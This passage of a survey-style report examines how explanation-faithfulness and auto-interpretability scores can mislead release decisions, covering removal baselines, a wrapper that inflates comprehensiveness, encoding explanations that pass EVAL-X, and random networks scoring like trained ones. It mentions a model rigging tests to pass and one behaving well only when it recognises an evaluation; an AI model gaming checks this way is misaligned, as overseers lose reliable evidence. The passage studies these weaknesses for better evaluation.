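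They also proved that the problem arises in the simplest kind of model, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In an invented example, a model outputs 3*a* + *b*, and the input has *a* = 1 and *b* = 5. Replacing *a* with zero lowers the output by 3, and replacing *b* with zero lowers it by 5, so a good explanation should rank *b* first. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, which averages 0.5, the output changes by an average of 1.5 through *a* and 0.5 through *b*, so *a* should rank first. Both rankings are correct, because *b* contributed more to this particular output, while the output is more sensitive to changes in *a*.

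For models of this kind, the proofs show that a zero baseline favours methods that use the input's value, and added noise favours Saliency and a closely related method. This may partly explain why Saliency did well with noise on MNIST. Most pixels in a digit image are black, which usually means zero, so replacing them with noise amounts to adding noise. But the digit network isn't linear, so the proofs don't strictly apply to it.

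Picard and colleagues argue that a good baseline should remove information without making the image unfamiliar. They measured information removal by how far the network's outputs fell, and unfamiliarity by how far the altered image lay from its nearest neighbour in the network's internal representation. No existing baseline did well on both measures. Even software that fills the missing region with a plausible replacement had this trade-off. For most of the baselines they tried, the network still assigned a class with high confidence when the image was made entirely of baseline and contained nothing to recognise.

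The insertion variant of the test starts with an image that is all baseline and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Its rankings changed far less across 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations. But 80% of the insertion score builds up while the image is still very unlike the training data, so the test may give the highest scores to whichever method makes the image look normal soonest. If so, the test would be reliable without being a valid test of faithfulness.

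They propose generating a separate baseline for each network, an image that leaves the last internal layer before the output at zero. They report a better trade-off than existing baselines achieve. However, a release gate using this method would test each network differently, so a threshold that suits one may not suit another.

### Whether the metrics agree

In *DocXEval*, the evaluation of models that read documents, five faithfulness metrics ranked 13 explanation methods very similarly. For two metrics, the ranking also changed little whether the test removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the features, so some settings matter much less than the baseline did on MNIST.

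The two metrics that didn't agree with any of the others seem to have been unsuitable. Monotonicity returns either 0 or 1, and it returned 0 most of the time because a little noise in the curve is enough to produce a 0. Infidelity gave nearly every explanation method the same score. Dropping both would remove some of the apparent disagreement without settling what faithfulness means.

But the five metrics that agreed all used the same baselines, so their agreement doesn't show that the ranking would stay the same with a different baseline. Changing the baseline reversed the result on MNIST.

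Explanation methods can also score well and still contradict one another. The three that did best overall in *DocXEval* disagreed about how a model sorted scanned pages by type. In one, which uses the model's internal attention weights, up to 80% of the most important features came from the page image. Another, integrated gradients, put most of the weight on the text. A release test that accepted both methods could leave a compliance officer with two approved explanations, without knowing whether the model relied on the text.

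On tabular data, the choice of metric can determine whether explanation methods appear to differ. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* scored the same explanations with two faithfulness metrics across 32 data sets. It compared LIME and Kernel SHAP with Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and measures how much the output changes. The scores below are for models of moderate accuracy, on cases that every model got right.

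| Explanation method | Faithfulness Estimate (1 is best) | Selectivity (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Ablation | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.51 |

With a threshold of 0.8 on Faithfulness Estimate, Feature Ablation would pass comfortably and the other two methods would fail badly. The three methods' Selectivity scores barely differ. According to the study, Feature Ablation scores high on Faithfulness Estimate because both perturb features in much the same way. A developer could therefore meet this threshold by switching explanation methods, without changing the model.

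Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement between sound metrics to differences in how each metric interprets an explanation. They rewrite eight faithfulness criteria in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. If they are right, better measurement can't remove the disagreement, because the metrics accurately measure different things.

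Their example is a notice that gives a refused borrower two reasons. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so the notice names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the figure for credit use is a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Whether to rank the factors by SHAP or by the effect of correcting them depends on whether the notice is meant to apportion responsibility or to help people fix their applications.

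The purpose of an explanation can also narrow the choice of baseline. The official interpretation of the US credit rule includes an example that compares a refused applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Shanklin and colleagues take this as support for a baseline close to the approval line. In their illustration, the Wells Fargo researchers used a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. There is no such rule for a digit classifier, because nobody has defined what it means for a pixel to be absent.

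Some of the disagreement may still be error. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the baseline changes the question or only how well a test answers it. In the linear example above, it seems to change the question, while a network's confident guesses about blank images look like error.

### Three ways to limit the tester's freedom

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the explanation methods under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. In their Mean Resilience Rank, the best of *M* methods gets 0 in a given setting, the next gets 1/*M*, and so on, so three methods get 0, 0.33 and 0.67. Averaged over four data sets, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41.

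With the standard settings, Saliency had the best score on three of the four data sets, including MNIST, but across all the settings it came last on all four. The gap between LRP and Kernel SHAP is too small to mean much, and some of the spreads printed beside the averages can't be right. LRP's average on ImageNet is 0.26 with a spread of zero, which is impossible when the only available values are 0, 0.33 and 0.67.

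The ranking method is useful for choosing between explanations, but it can't supply a pass mark. A rank depends on which explanation methods are compared, so a poor one does well against worse ones. A firm that used only one explanation method would always get 0, the best possible result. The researchers also acknowledge that someone has to decide which settings count as reasonable, and that a careless list could make manipulation easier. Testing all the settings also takes a lot of computing.

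A release gate could apply the idea by requiring a system to pass under every setting on an agreed list. If the list contained only noise and blur and the pass mark were 20, none of the three explanation methods would pass on MNIST.

Another approach is to fix the protocol before anyone sees the scores. *DocXEval* chose its baselines by a stated rule. It replaced a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the input with each candidate baseline, repeated this three times, and selected the baseline that reduced the model's performance least. The rationale was that every baseline removes information, so an unusually large drop probably comes from unfamiliar inputs.

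Anyone can repeat that procedure, and a tester who follows it can't switch from noise to blur after a bad result. It may still lead to the wrong baseline, because the least damaging replacement could be the one that leaves the most information behind, the trade-off Picard and colleagues found. Committing to a protocol also does little good if the developer writes it after trying several versions in private, so someone else should write it, or at least register it, before testing starts.

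The remaining approach is to build tasks where the right answer is known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extends an earlier test that used computer-generated birds. Each bird has separate parts, such as a beak and wings. The software measures how much the wings mattered to a model by producing the same bird without wings and recording the change in the model's output. The wingless bird is a clean image, with no patch of noise where the wings were. The new framework does the same for black-and-white images, tables and time series. The paper uses it to test nine explanation methods and reports significant limitations in current methods.

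The framework defines the right answer by what the model uses, even if that is something it shouldn't rely on, such as a postcode. Its answer key defines a part's importance as the change in output when that part alone is removed. That definition is a choice, and like an ordinary removal test, it fails when features are redundant. If a model can recognise a bird by its beak or its wings alone, both have an importance of zero in the key, and SHAP is marked wrong for dividing the credit between them. Synthetic tasks can expose an explanation method that fails on easy cases, but success on artificial birds is weak evidence that a method will work on a fraud detector with hundreds of overlapping features.

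### What a repeatable threshold would say

"A faithfulness score below 20" isn't a usable rule. A version that another laboratory could apply would have to be closer to this invented one:

- Use version 4 of the classifier and the listed 1,000 test images.
- Explain the digit that the classifier predicts for each image, using Kernel SHAP with 200 samples, a black baseline and the stated random seed.
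- Remove 28 pixels at a time, highest attribution first, until every pixel has gone. Replace them with uniform random noise between 0 and 1, generated from a second stated seed.
- After each step, record the probability that the classifier gives to its original answer. Average over the 28 steps and then over the images.
- Pass the system if the average is below 0.71 and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is too.

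The 0.71 is the old pass mark of 20 divided by 28 steps. Two testers who followed these instructions should get nearly the same result. If the rule left out the baseline, they could reach opposite verdicts in good faith. A change to any setting should cancel the threshold until someone rechecks it, as Zeloni and colleagues' gate requires when a firm changes its judge model.

The rule would still need a reason for choosing noise over blur, and evidence that systems scoring below 0.71 are better to release than those scoring above it. None of these experiments provides that evidence. If the test is fully specified, developers also know exactly what to aim for, and they can change the model as well as the explanation method to pass it.

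## Text classifiers whose scores rose while their explanations stayed the same

A developer can raise a model's faithfulness score without changing its explanations, by changing how the model responds to the test. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did this to a set of text classifiers in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. The classifiers' scores rose several-fold, while their answers and explanations on ordinary documents stayed almost exactly the same.

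Each explanation highlighted the 10% of a document's words with the highest attributions. Hsia and colleagues scored the explanations on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using the classifier's confidence in its original answer. They reversed the usual sign of sufficiency, so higher is better for both scores and their sum can't exceed 1.

In the paper's example, a classifier labels a short film review positive with confidence 0.7. Without the highlighted words, its confidence in that label is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

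Masked reviews don't look like real ones, and software can easily tell them apart. Hsia and colleagues put a wrapper around each classifier that returned the classifier's normal output for whole reviews. The wrapper pushed the confidence towards zero when the highlighted words were missing and towards one when only those words remained. In the example, the confidence without the highlighted words falls from 0.4 to 0.0, and comprehensiveness becomes 0.7 − 0.0 = 0.7, the maximum for that review.

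The results below are for Movies, a collection of film reviews.

| Method for choosing the highlighted words | Comprehensiveness, original classifier | Comprehensiveness with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

If a release rule required a score of at least 0.5, all four methods would fail with the original classifier and pass with the wrapper. F1, a measure of how accurately the classifier sorts the reviews, was 92.4 with and without the wrapper. The wrapper also reversed the ranking of the three real methods, moving LIME from the highest score to the lowest.

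Sufficiency rose by only 0.05 on average, because the original classifier was already 86% confident on the highlighted words alone.

The paper reports identical scores for random words on Movies and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, so one of those rows is probably a copying error. But the score for random words also rose from 0.10 to 0.75 on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension set, so the finding doesn't depend on the doubtful row. The wrapper lowered F1 by up to 1.5 points on two data sets, presumably because it sometimes misclassified a whole document as a masked one.

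### Why random words beat real explanations

Random words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored on the original classifier. Film reviews tend to repeat their verdict, and the original classifier was still 78% confident on average without the highlighted words, so even a very good explanation would get a low score. The wrapper cut the confidence to almost nothing whichever words were missing, so the score hardly depended on which words the explanation had picked.

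Normal use doesn't determine how a classifier should treat a review with words removed, so two classifiers can agree on every real review and still have comprehensiveness scores of 0.18 and 0.89. Much of the score depends on behaviour that customers will never encounter.

A reviewer could catch this wrapper by measuring accuracy on the masked reviews. These keep nine-tenths of their words, so a person could usually tell whether a review was positive, but the wrapper turns most of the classifier's correct answers into wrong ones. A milder wrapper would be harder to spot but would raise the score less.

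The explanations were the same before and after the scores rose, so comparing them would reveal nothing. Developers didn't need to alter the explanations here, though they can do so to hide the real basis for a model's decisions.

### EVAL-X and explanations that give away the answer

The second experiment concerned EVAL-X, a score from *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). It applies to systems in which one component selects words from a document and another classifies the document from those words alone. If the two are trained together, the first can encode the answer in its selection, for example by selecting a comma for every negative review and a full stop for every positive one. The second would then classify the reviews accurately, but the selection would be worthless as an explanation.

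EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator model, trained to predict the correct label from randomly masked documents. The evaluator never learned the code, so it should do badly when given only a comma. Its training also makes masked documents more familiar to it than to an ordinary classifier.

Hsia and colleagues chose words using only the classifier's answer and word counts from the training data. If the answer was "positive", they highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of positive reviews. They counted an explanation as detected by EVAL-X if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10% below the classifier's 92.5%. Explanations with five words were detected, because the evaluator's accuracy was 77.6%. Accuracy rose to 83.7% with ten words, just high enough to avoid detection, and to 92.4% with 100.

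These explanations carry some information, since words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive. EVAL-X is arguably right to reward them if the goal is to identify what supports the label. But nobody looked inside the classifier to choose them, so a high score isn't evidence of how the classifier reached its answer.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) replied with a precise definition of the problem in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes the answer if you can learn more about the answer from which features it selected than from the values of those features. In their example, an explanation selects a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but the choice between them shows whether pneumonia is likely.

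An explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score provably can't be encoding. This guarantee no longer holds when explanations have to be short, because they may then be unable to reach that score. In a test on pictures of cats and dogs, an explanation chosen using the prediction scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, higher than the −0.61 for an uninformative explanation that didn't encode the prediction.

Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

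STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (the extra information in the choice of features)

The penalty is zero only for explanations that don't encode. With α set to 20, the honest explanation stayed at −0.61 and the encoding one fell to −1.30. Puli and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, honest explanations always score higher than encoding ones if the software estimates the extra information correctly. The software has to learn that quantity from data, and they acknowledge that a poor estimate can produce a wrong verdict.

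Puli and colleagues also distinguish explaining the data from explaining a model. When the goal is to explain a model, the evaluator would learn from the model's own answers to whole documents. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper doesn't change those answers, so it shouldn't raise the resulting score. The drawback is that a word can predict the model's answer even if the model doesn't use it.

### How a score loses its meaning once it becomes a target

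A wrapper is deliberate, but a score can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. If a lender trains 30 equally accurate versions of a credit model and releases the one with the highest comprehensiveness score, it may unknowingly pick the version whose output drops most when information is missing. That would be a defect for applicants with incomplete files.

Researchers make a similar inference when they compare models. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) compares a new design with a standard one by setting the highest-ranked features to zero. The new design loses more performance, which the paper presents as evidence of greater faithfulness. The larger drop could also mean that the new design is more sensitive to zeroed features. The paper also zeroes random features, and the difference between the two drops would be better evidence than the targeted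 drop alone.

Training can have the same effect as selection. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, found that training language models on preferences can make their written reasoning less faithful.

Hsia and colleagues don't think the developer is necessarily at fault. Benchmarks are meant to make people try to improve their scores, and a good benchmark makes that hard to do without real progress. Their example is ImageNet, where lowering the error rate required advances in computer vision. A regulator may want to punish a developer who builds a wrapper but not one who picks the best of 30 models, though the score is poor evidence in both cases.

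*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes how a score can become less reliable over time. Someone checks the score on existing systems and finds that it tracks what people value. Developers then build new systems to do well on it. The original check may no longer apply, because it covered systems that weren't built to score well.

Researchers looked for this effect on the leaderboard for HotpotQA, where systems answer questions from Wikipedia articles and select the sentences that support each answer. The main score compares the answers and the selected sentences with references. Seventy-five paid participants rated ten of the submitted systems and five artificial ones. Over about three years of submissions, the correlation between the main score and people's ratings went from moderately positive to weak, and for some ratings to negative.

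The evidence is limited because each correlation covers a 12-month window that can contain only a few of the ten systems. Later systems may also have been too similar in quality for the ratings to distinguish them. People rated how useful and understandable the explanations seemed, not how faithful they were. Even apart from the trend, the score was a poor guide to usability. An artificial system that returned the reference answers and sentences had a perfect score, but people rated seven real systems as more usable.

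Schuff and colleagues recommend regularly rechecking scores against people, reporting several scores without averaging them, and continuing to run user studies. For a release gate, someone would have to remeasure how often safe and unsafe systems pass after developers have started aiming for the threshold. That would also help answer the question Pathak left open, whether a firm could improve its debt score without improving its governance.

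### Optimising the score openly

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, take almost the opposite view. They ask why anyone should use LIME or SHAP instead of searching for the explanation with the best score, if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure what makes an explanation good.

Their search ranks the words in a sentence one at a time. It tries each word as the most important, keeps up to 100 of the best partial rankings, adds another word to each and repeats until every word is ranked. Their version of comprehensiveness averages over every number of removed words, so their figures aren't comparable with those in the table above. On a film-review classifier, the search scored 0.74, LIME 0.68 and SHAP 0.61. The search took slightly less time than LIME.

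Goodhart's law suggests that explanations found this way would do badly on other tests, so Zhou and Shah tried four. Removing words in the search's order changed the classifier's answer after 25% of the words were gone, compared with 28% for LIME's order and 36% for SHAP's. On two tests that remove one word at a time, the search was competitive but not the best. Random explanations scored highest on the last test, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in the test.

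They also ran a test that nobody can optimise for directly. They assigned labels to reviews at random, planted words that matched the labels, and trained a new classifier, which could only succeed by using the planted words. The explanation methods had no access to the list of these words. With one kind of clue, the search ranked 92% of the planted words correctly, compared with 84% for LIME. With another, the search ranked 60% correctly, compared with 65% for SHAP.

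This is decent evidence that optimising an explanation doesn't have to ruin it, as long as the model stays fixed. In a release decision, the provider usually controls the model, which makes most of these checks much less convincing. The four other tests also run the model on text with missing words, so a wrapper could raise those scores too, although text with only one word missing would be harder to recognise. The planted-word test requires a newly trained model, so it can show that the explanation method works but not that the provider's model has no wrapper.

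A regulator could still require every provider to use the same search. Providers could then no longer raise their scores by switching explanation methods or, if the regulator also fixed the protocol, by choosing favourable test settings. But every provider's explanations would be close to the best possible for its model, so differences in the score would come almost entirely from the models, and mostly from how easily each model's output changes when a few words are removed.

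Keeping the test documents secret wouldn't solve the problem either. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper worked on new reviews because it had learned to recognise masked text in general. An outside tester would need a frozen copy of the complete system, including any wrapper, and would have to check its behaviour on masked documents as well as its score.

### Scores and models designed to resist inflation

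More recent work can rule out some easy tricks for raising scores. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) studies the explanations that language models write for their own answers. Its tests insert a word into the input and check whether the model's answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the word.

An older score, the Counterfactual Test, counts how many of the words that changed the answer appear in the explanation. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the entire input every time. Siegel and colleagues' replacement, the phi-CCT, measures the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Repeating the input no longer helps, because explanations have to mention the words that changed the answer more often than the words that didn't.

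A score is α-gameable if a model could reach α with explanations that carry no information about what affected its answers. The Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable, while the phi-CCT is provably at most 0-gameable. By analogy, comprehensiveness is at least 0.65-gameable on film reviews, because random words reached that score.

The proof covers only explanations that carry no information. A model that reacts strongly to some oddly placed words and mentions exactly those in its explanations would get a perfect phi-CCT, even if its explanations of ordinary questions were as poor as before. Hsia and colleagues exploited the same kind of difference between test inputs and ordinary ones.

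Another approach is to train the model on masked text, so that it has already seen text with missing words before a removal test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that their company, Guide Labs, trained to fill in missing words. The company reports that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

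Training a model to fill gaps in text should reduce accidental distortions, because the model learns what a gap means. It doesn't stop a provider from adding a wrapper afterwards, but it would make the wrapper easier to detect. The trained model should predict well from masked text, and a wrapper like Hsia and colleagues' would make it fail to do so.

Guide Labs also made interpretability part of the training objective, and reports that all its interpretability metrics improved as it used more computing power. Some of these metrics, such as how accurately the model predicts human-readable concepts, seem close to what the training rewards. The improvement may well be real, but tests that the training didn't target would be more convincing.

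Testers with access to a model's internals can examine more than its output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) evaluates explanations of image models against the models' internal computation on the unmasked image. This kind of comparison would probably reveal a wrapper that sends masked inputs down a separate route.

Direct intervention can also reveal failures that wouldn't show in a single score. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied SHAP to internal features of GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, using sentences with known changes. SHAP scored 0.79 at locating sentiment they had inserted and 0.52 at locating sentiment they had deleted, where 0.5 is guessing. They conclude that agreement between attributions shouldn't replace checks on cause and effect.

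Common practice has changed less. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a July 2026 survey, still lists comprehensiveness and sufficiency among the measures of faithfulness. It also lists a test of whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline input. SHAP's attributions add up this way by construction, so a release gate using this test would pass every correctly calculated SHAP explanation of any model.

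## Untrained language models that scored like trained ones

A test that every model passes, like the adding-up test for SHAP, can't help anyone decide which models to release. Auto-interpretability scores, which rate machine-written descriptions of a language model's internal components, have a related but less obvious weakness. Researchers found that untrained models received scores similar to those of trained ones.

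The components are usually the latents of a sparse autoencoder. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called the token's activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because one number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list by adding together a few patterns, called latents, from a large stock. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as legal terms or DNA sequences. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents for one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, or 32 latents for every number in the list.

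### From a latent to a score

An autoencoder has far too many latents for people to describe by hand, so language models do most of the work:

1. Software runs the network on a large body of text and collects the passages in which a latent is most active.
2. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. A language model receives the description and some new passages, and predicts where the latent is active.
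4. Software compares the predictions with the latent's real activity.

Step 3 has several versions. In detection, the model predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the software highlights some tokens and the model labels them as fitting the description or not. In simulation, the model predicts how active the latent is on every token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the actual activations.

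*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses detection with 20 new passages, ten active and ten silent, so guessing scores 0.5. If a description reads "words about funerals" and the model correctly identifies nine active and nine silent passages, the score is 18/20, or 0.9. But if the latent responds to all religious ceremonies, four of the active passages might be about weddings. The model would miss those, and the score might fall to 14/20, or 0.7.

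An automated explanation score measures how well a description predicts a latent's activity. Researchers often compare designs by their average score over many latents. *Sparse Transformer* reports an average of 0.866 for its proposed design and 0.605 for an ordinary one with the same prediction error, and presents this as evidence that the new design is easier to interpret.

### Networks with nothing to reveal

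Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether the scores could be used to distinguish a trained network from a random one. They posted the work in January 2025, and it appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

A network with random weights is a good control because it has learned nothing that a description of its latents could reveal. Any pattern in its activations must come from the text it processes or from its architecture. If a high score were evidence that people understood what training had put into a network, random networks should score badly.

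The researchers used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate autoencoders on several versions of each network:

- The trained network.
- The network at "step 0", with the random weights it had before training began.
- Two re-randomised networks, in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights. One version kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network, and the other randomised those too.
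- A noise control, which kept the trained weights but fed in fresh random numbers for every token, so that "cat" looked different each time it appeared.

The researchers sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and made the fuzzing predictions. The score was the chance that Llama rated a correctly highlighted example above an incorrectly highlighted one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

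The paper presents its main results as curves, but it also lists scores for 16 latents from each version of the largest network, two from each of eight layers. The table averages these scores, leaving out step 0. Entropy measures how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens, and is near zero for a latent that responds to only one token.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Average score | Average score in the two deepest layers | Average entropy |
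|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Re-randomised completely | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Sixteen latents is a small sample, and only four of them come from the deepest layers. The full curves show the same broad pattern, with the random networks close to the trained one and far from the noise control. Measures of how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activations were also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

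On these figures, a release rule requiring an average score of 0.8 would pass both re-randomised networks, although neither can predict text. One latent in the completely randomised network responded only to the word "vegetables", and its description, which identified that word, scored 0.960. A latent in the trained network, described as covering death, mourning and memorials, scored 0.867. Descriptions score higher when they predict activity well, and activity is easiest to predict when it depends on a single word.

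This may also explain why the trained network scored lowest of the three in its deepest layers. Its entropy rose with depth, which suggests its later latents responded to more abstract things, while the random networks' latents stayed simple throughout. Training seems to have produced the kind of latent an investigator would most want to understand, and those latents were harder to describe using the scoring method.

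### Why random weights leave readable latents

Each token always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and fixed random weights always transform it in the same way. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Let *z* be a mostly zero list that records the few things present in the input, and let the network receive *x* = *Dz*, a dense mixture of them. A random layer multiplies this by a matrix *W*, giving *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the mixture but leaves *z* intact for an autoencoder to recover.

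Real networks also include nonlinear steps, and the researchers' experiments with toy data suggest that random networks may even sharpen this structure. The researchers don't determine which effect matters more. The noise control's score falls to chance, which fits either explanation, because the control removes the consistent link between a token and its numbers.

Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder's latents reflect complex, learned computation. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained networks. They recommend routinely comparing interpretability methods with random networks and developing measures of what the latents do in the network's computation. They offer entropy as a preliminary measure of how abstract a latent is, but entropy alone is inadequate because the noise control has the highest entropy in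 the table. High entropy combined with a high score is more informative, since they found that combination only in trained networks.

The experiments used one family of models, one collection of text and one model for writing descriptions, so the size of the effect could differ with others.

### What other researchers found

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports the same result with detection instead of fuzzing, finding high scores on a randomly initialised GPT-2. It also proposes training the autoencoder several times from different random starting points to see which latents reappear. The latents from the random GPT-2 did not. This check would be hard for trained networks to pass too, because autoencoders trained on the same data often learn different latents.

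*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared the trained Pythia-1B with its untrained (step-0) version. The trained network scored only slightly higher on auto-interpretability but clearly higher on most of the tests that use labelled concepts, so other tests can detect a difference that auto-interpretability largely misses. The untrained network scored higher on one of the labelled-concept tests, Targeted Probe Perturbation. Chanin audited the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised against using that test at all.

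Some scoring methods do separate trained networks from untrained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaning in a network's raw dimensions, without an autoencoder. Its average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for random versions of them. Only 11 of 525 candidates in the random networks reached the paper's threshold of 0.75, all in one model. The comparison used a single random seed, but it helps readers interpret the threshold in a way that an average score of 0.8 alone does not.

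Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. One version still left room for some learning, because each latent's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point.

Their other experiment matters more for safety. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns, both common and rare, and checked how many each autoencoder found. Three of the four designs recovered 7–9% and the best recovered 43%, although all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The autoencoders found almost only the most common patterns. A reviewer deciding whether to release a model is often looking for something rare, such as a response to an unusual trigger phrase. If real networks behave like the artificial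 data, a rare pattern may have no latent, and an average over the existing latents won't show that it is missing.

### High scores without reading the description

One of Heap and colleagues' random latents has the description "Polite expressions of gratitude", which scored 0.946. None of the five passages printed beside it expresses thanks, but all of them contain the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and "Découvrir". Heap and colleagues don't comment on the mismatch. The description may have come from other passages, or the scoring model may have answered correctly without an accurate description.

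*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that the second explanation is possible in similar tests. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents, stores the results of past fuzzing tests. Its software cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so the peak is usually the ninth token. Chen tried a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is highlighted. On 500 latents of GPT-2 Small, the rule's accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

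Neuronpedia doesn't record which tokens it highlighted, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software's code. If the highlights in silent passages fell at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be clear. The rule gave few wrong answers, and the language models rarely made the same mistakes. The models may well have been reading the descriptions, but the score can't prove that they were.

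A better test compares each description with one that belongs to a different latent. Chen did this on ordinary passages cut at random points, using simulation and a commercial scoring model called Jev. Across 49 latents, the average correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the best result a rule can achieve without the description.

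Shuffling the descriptions wouldn't expose the "vegetables" latent, because its description is correct and would easily beat a shuffled one. Exposing it takes a comparison with a random network, which tests whether a high score requires anything that training produced. Shuffling tests only whether the score depends on the description, so an evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about a trained model needs both comparisons.

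### Stable averages and unstable latents

The scores of individual latents are also hard to reproduce. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the source texts, the random sample of passages, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of those descriptions. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder did. Drawing a new sample of passages from the same texts almost completely changed which latents ranked in the top ten on three of the four scores tested. Detection scores were the most stable overall, while fuzzing scores were unreliable under every change, including a simple rewording of the description.

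The averages hid much of this. Pythia-160M's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. An average could therefore look dependable enough to use as a release criterion while giving little guidance about which latents to trust. As with the removal tests on image classifiers, a threshold would have to specify the whole procedure, including its settings, and would still need a random network for comparison.

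### Thresholds and investigations

Some newer scores test how a latent affects the network's output. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses a measure in which the network continues a random piece of text twice, once with the latent strengthened and once with it removed. A language model then judges whether the continuations match the description. A random network should do badly on this test because it produces gibberish either way. *FADE* (2025) combines several measures, including whether a description is precise enough for a language model to write new text that activates the latent. It warns that tuning a description method on only one measure can produce worse descriptions, a risk that a release gate would also create.

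None of these papers proposes a minimum auto-interpretability score for releasing a model, and a high score would be poor evidence of safety even with the right controls. An accurate description of a harmful latent, such as one for writing malware, would count as a success, just as an accurate description of the lender's rule of refusing people by postcode would. Whoever decides on release would still need to know when such latents become active and what the model does as a result.

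Latents can be more useful as leads in an investigation. When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on its capabilities and risks. Suppose that, while preparing one, reviewers find that a latent described as "text that looks like a test" is active throughout a safety evaluation. They can suppress it and run the evaluation again. If the model behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test, and the original result may overstate how safe it is. The reviewers would also have to suppress unrelated latents for comparison, because any interference with the network might make it behave worse.

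## Language models' written reasoning as evidence for release

Reviewers can sometimes investigate why a language model behaved as it did by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This requires access to the text but not an autoencoder. If a model that is supposed to repair a program writes "I can't fix this, so I'll make the test always pass", the reviewer knows what to look for in the code.

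A chain of thought looks like an explanation because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to reach that answer. A model that has written "17 × 24 = 408" can use that number later, and it can't solve a hard enough problem without writing something down.

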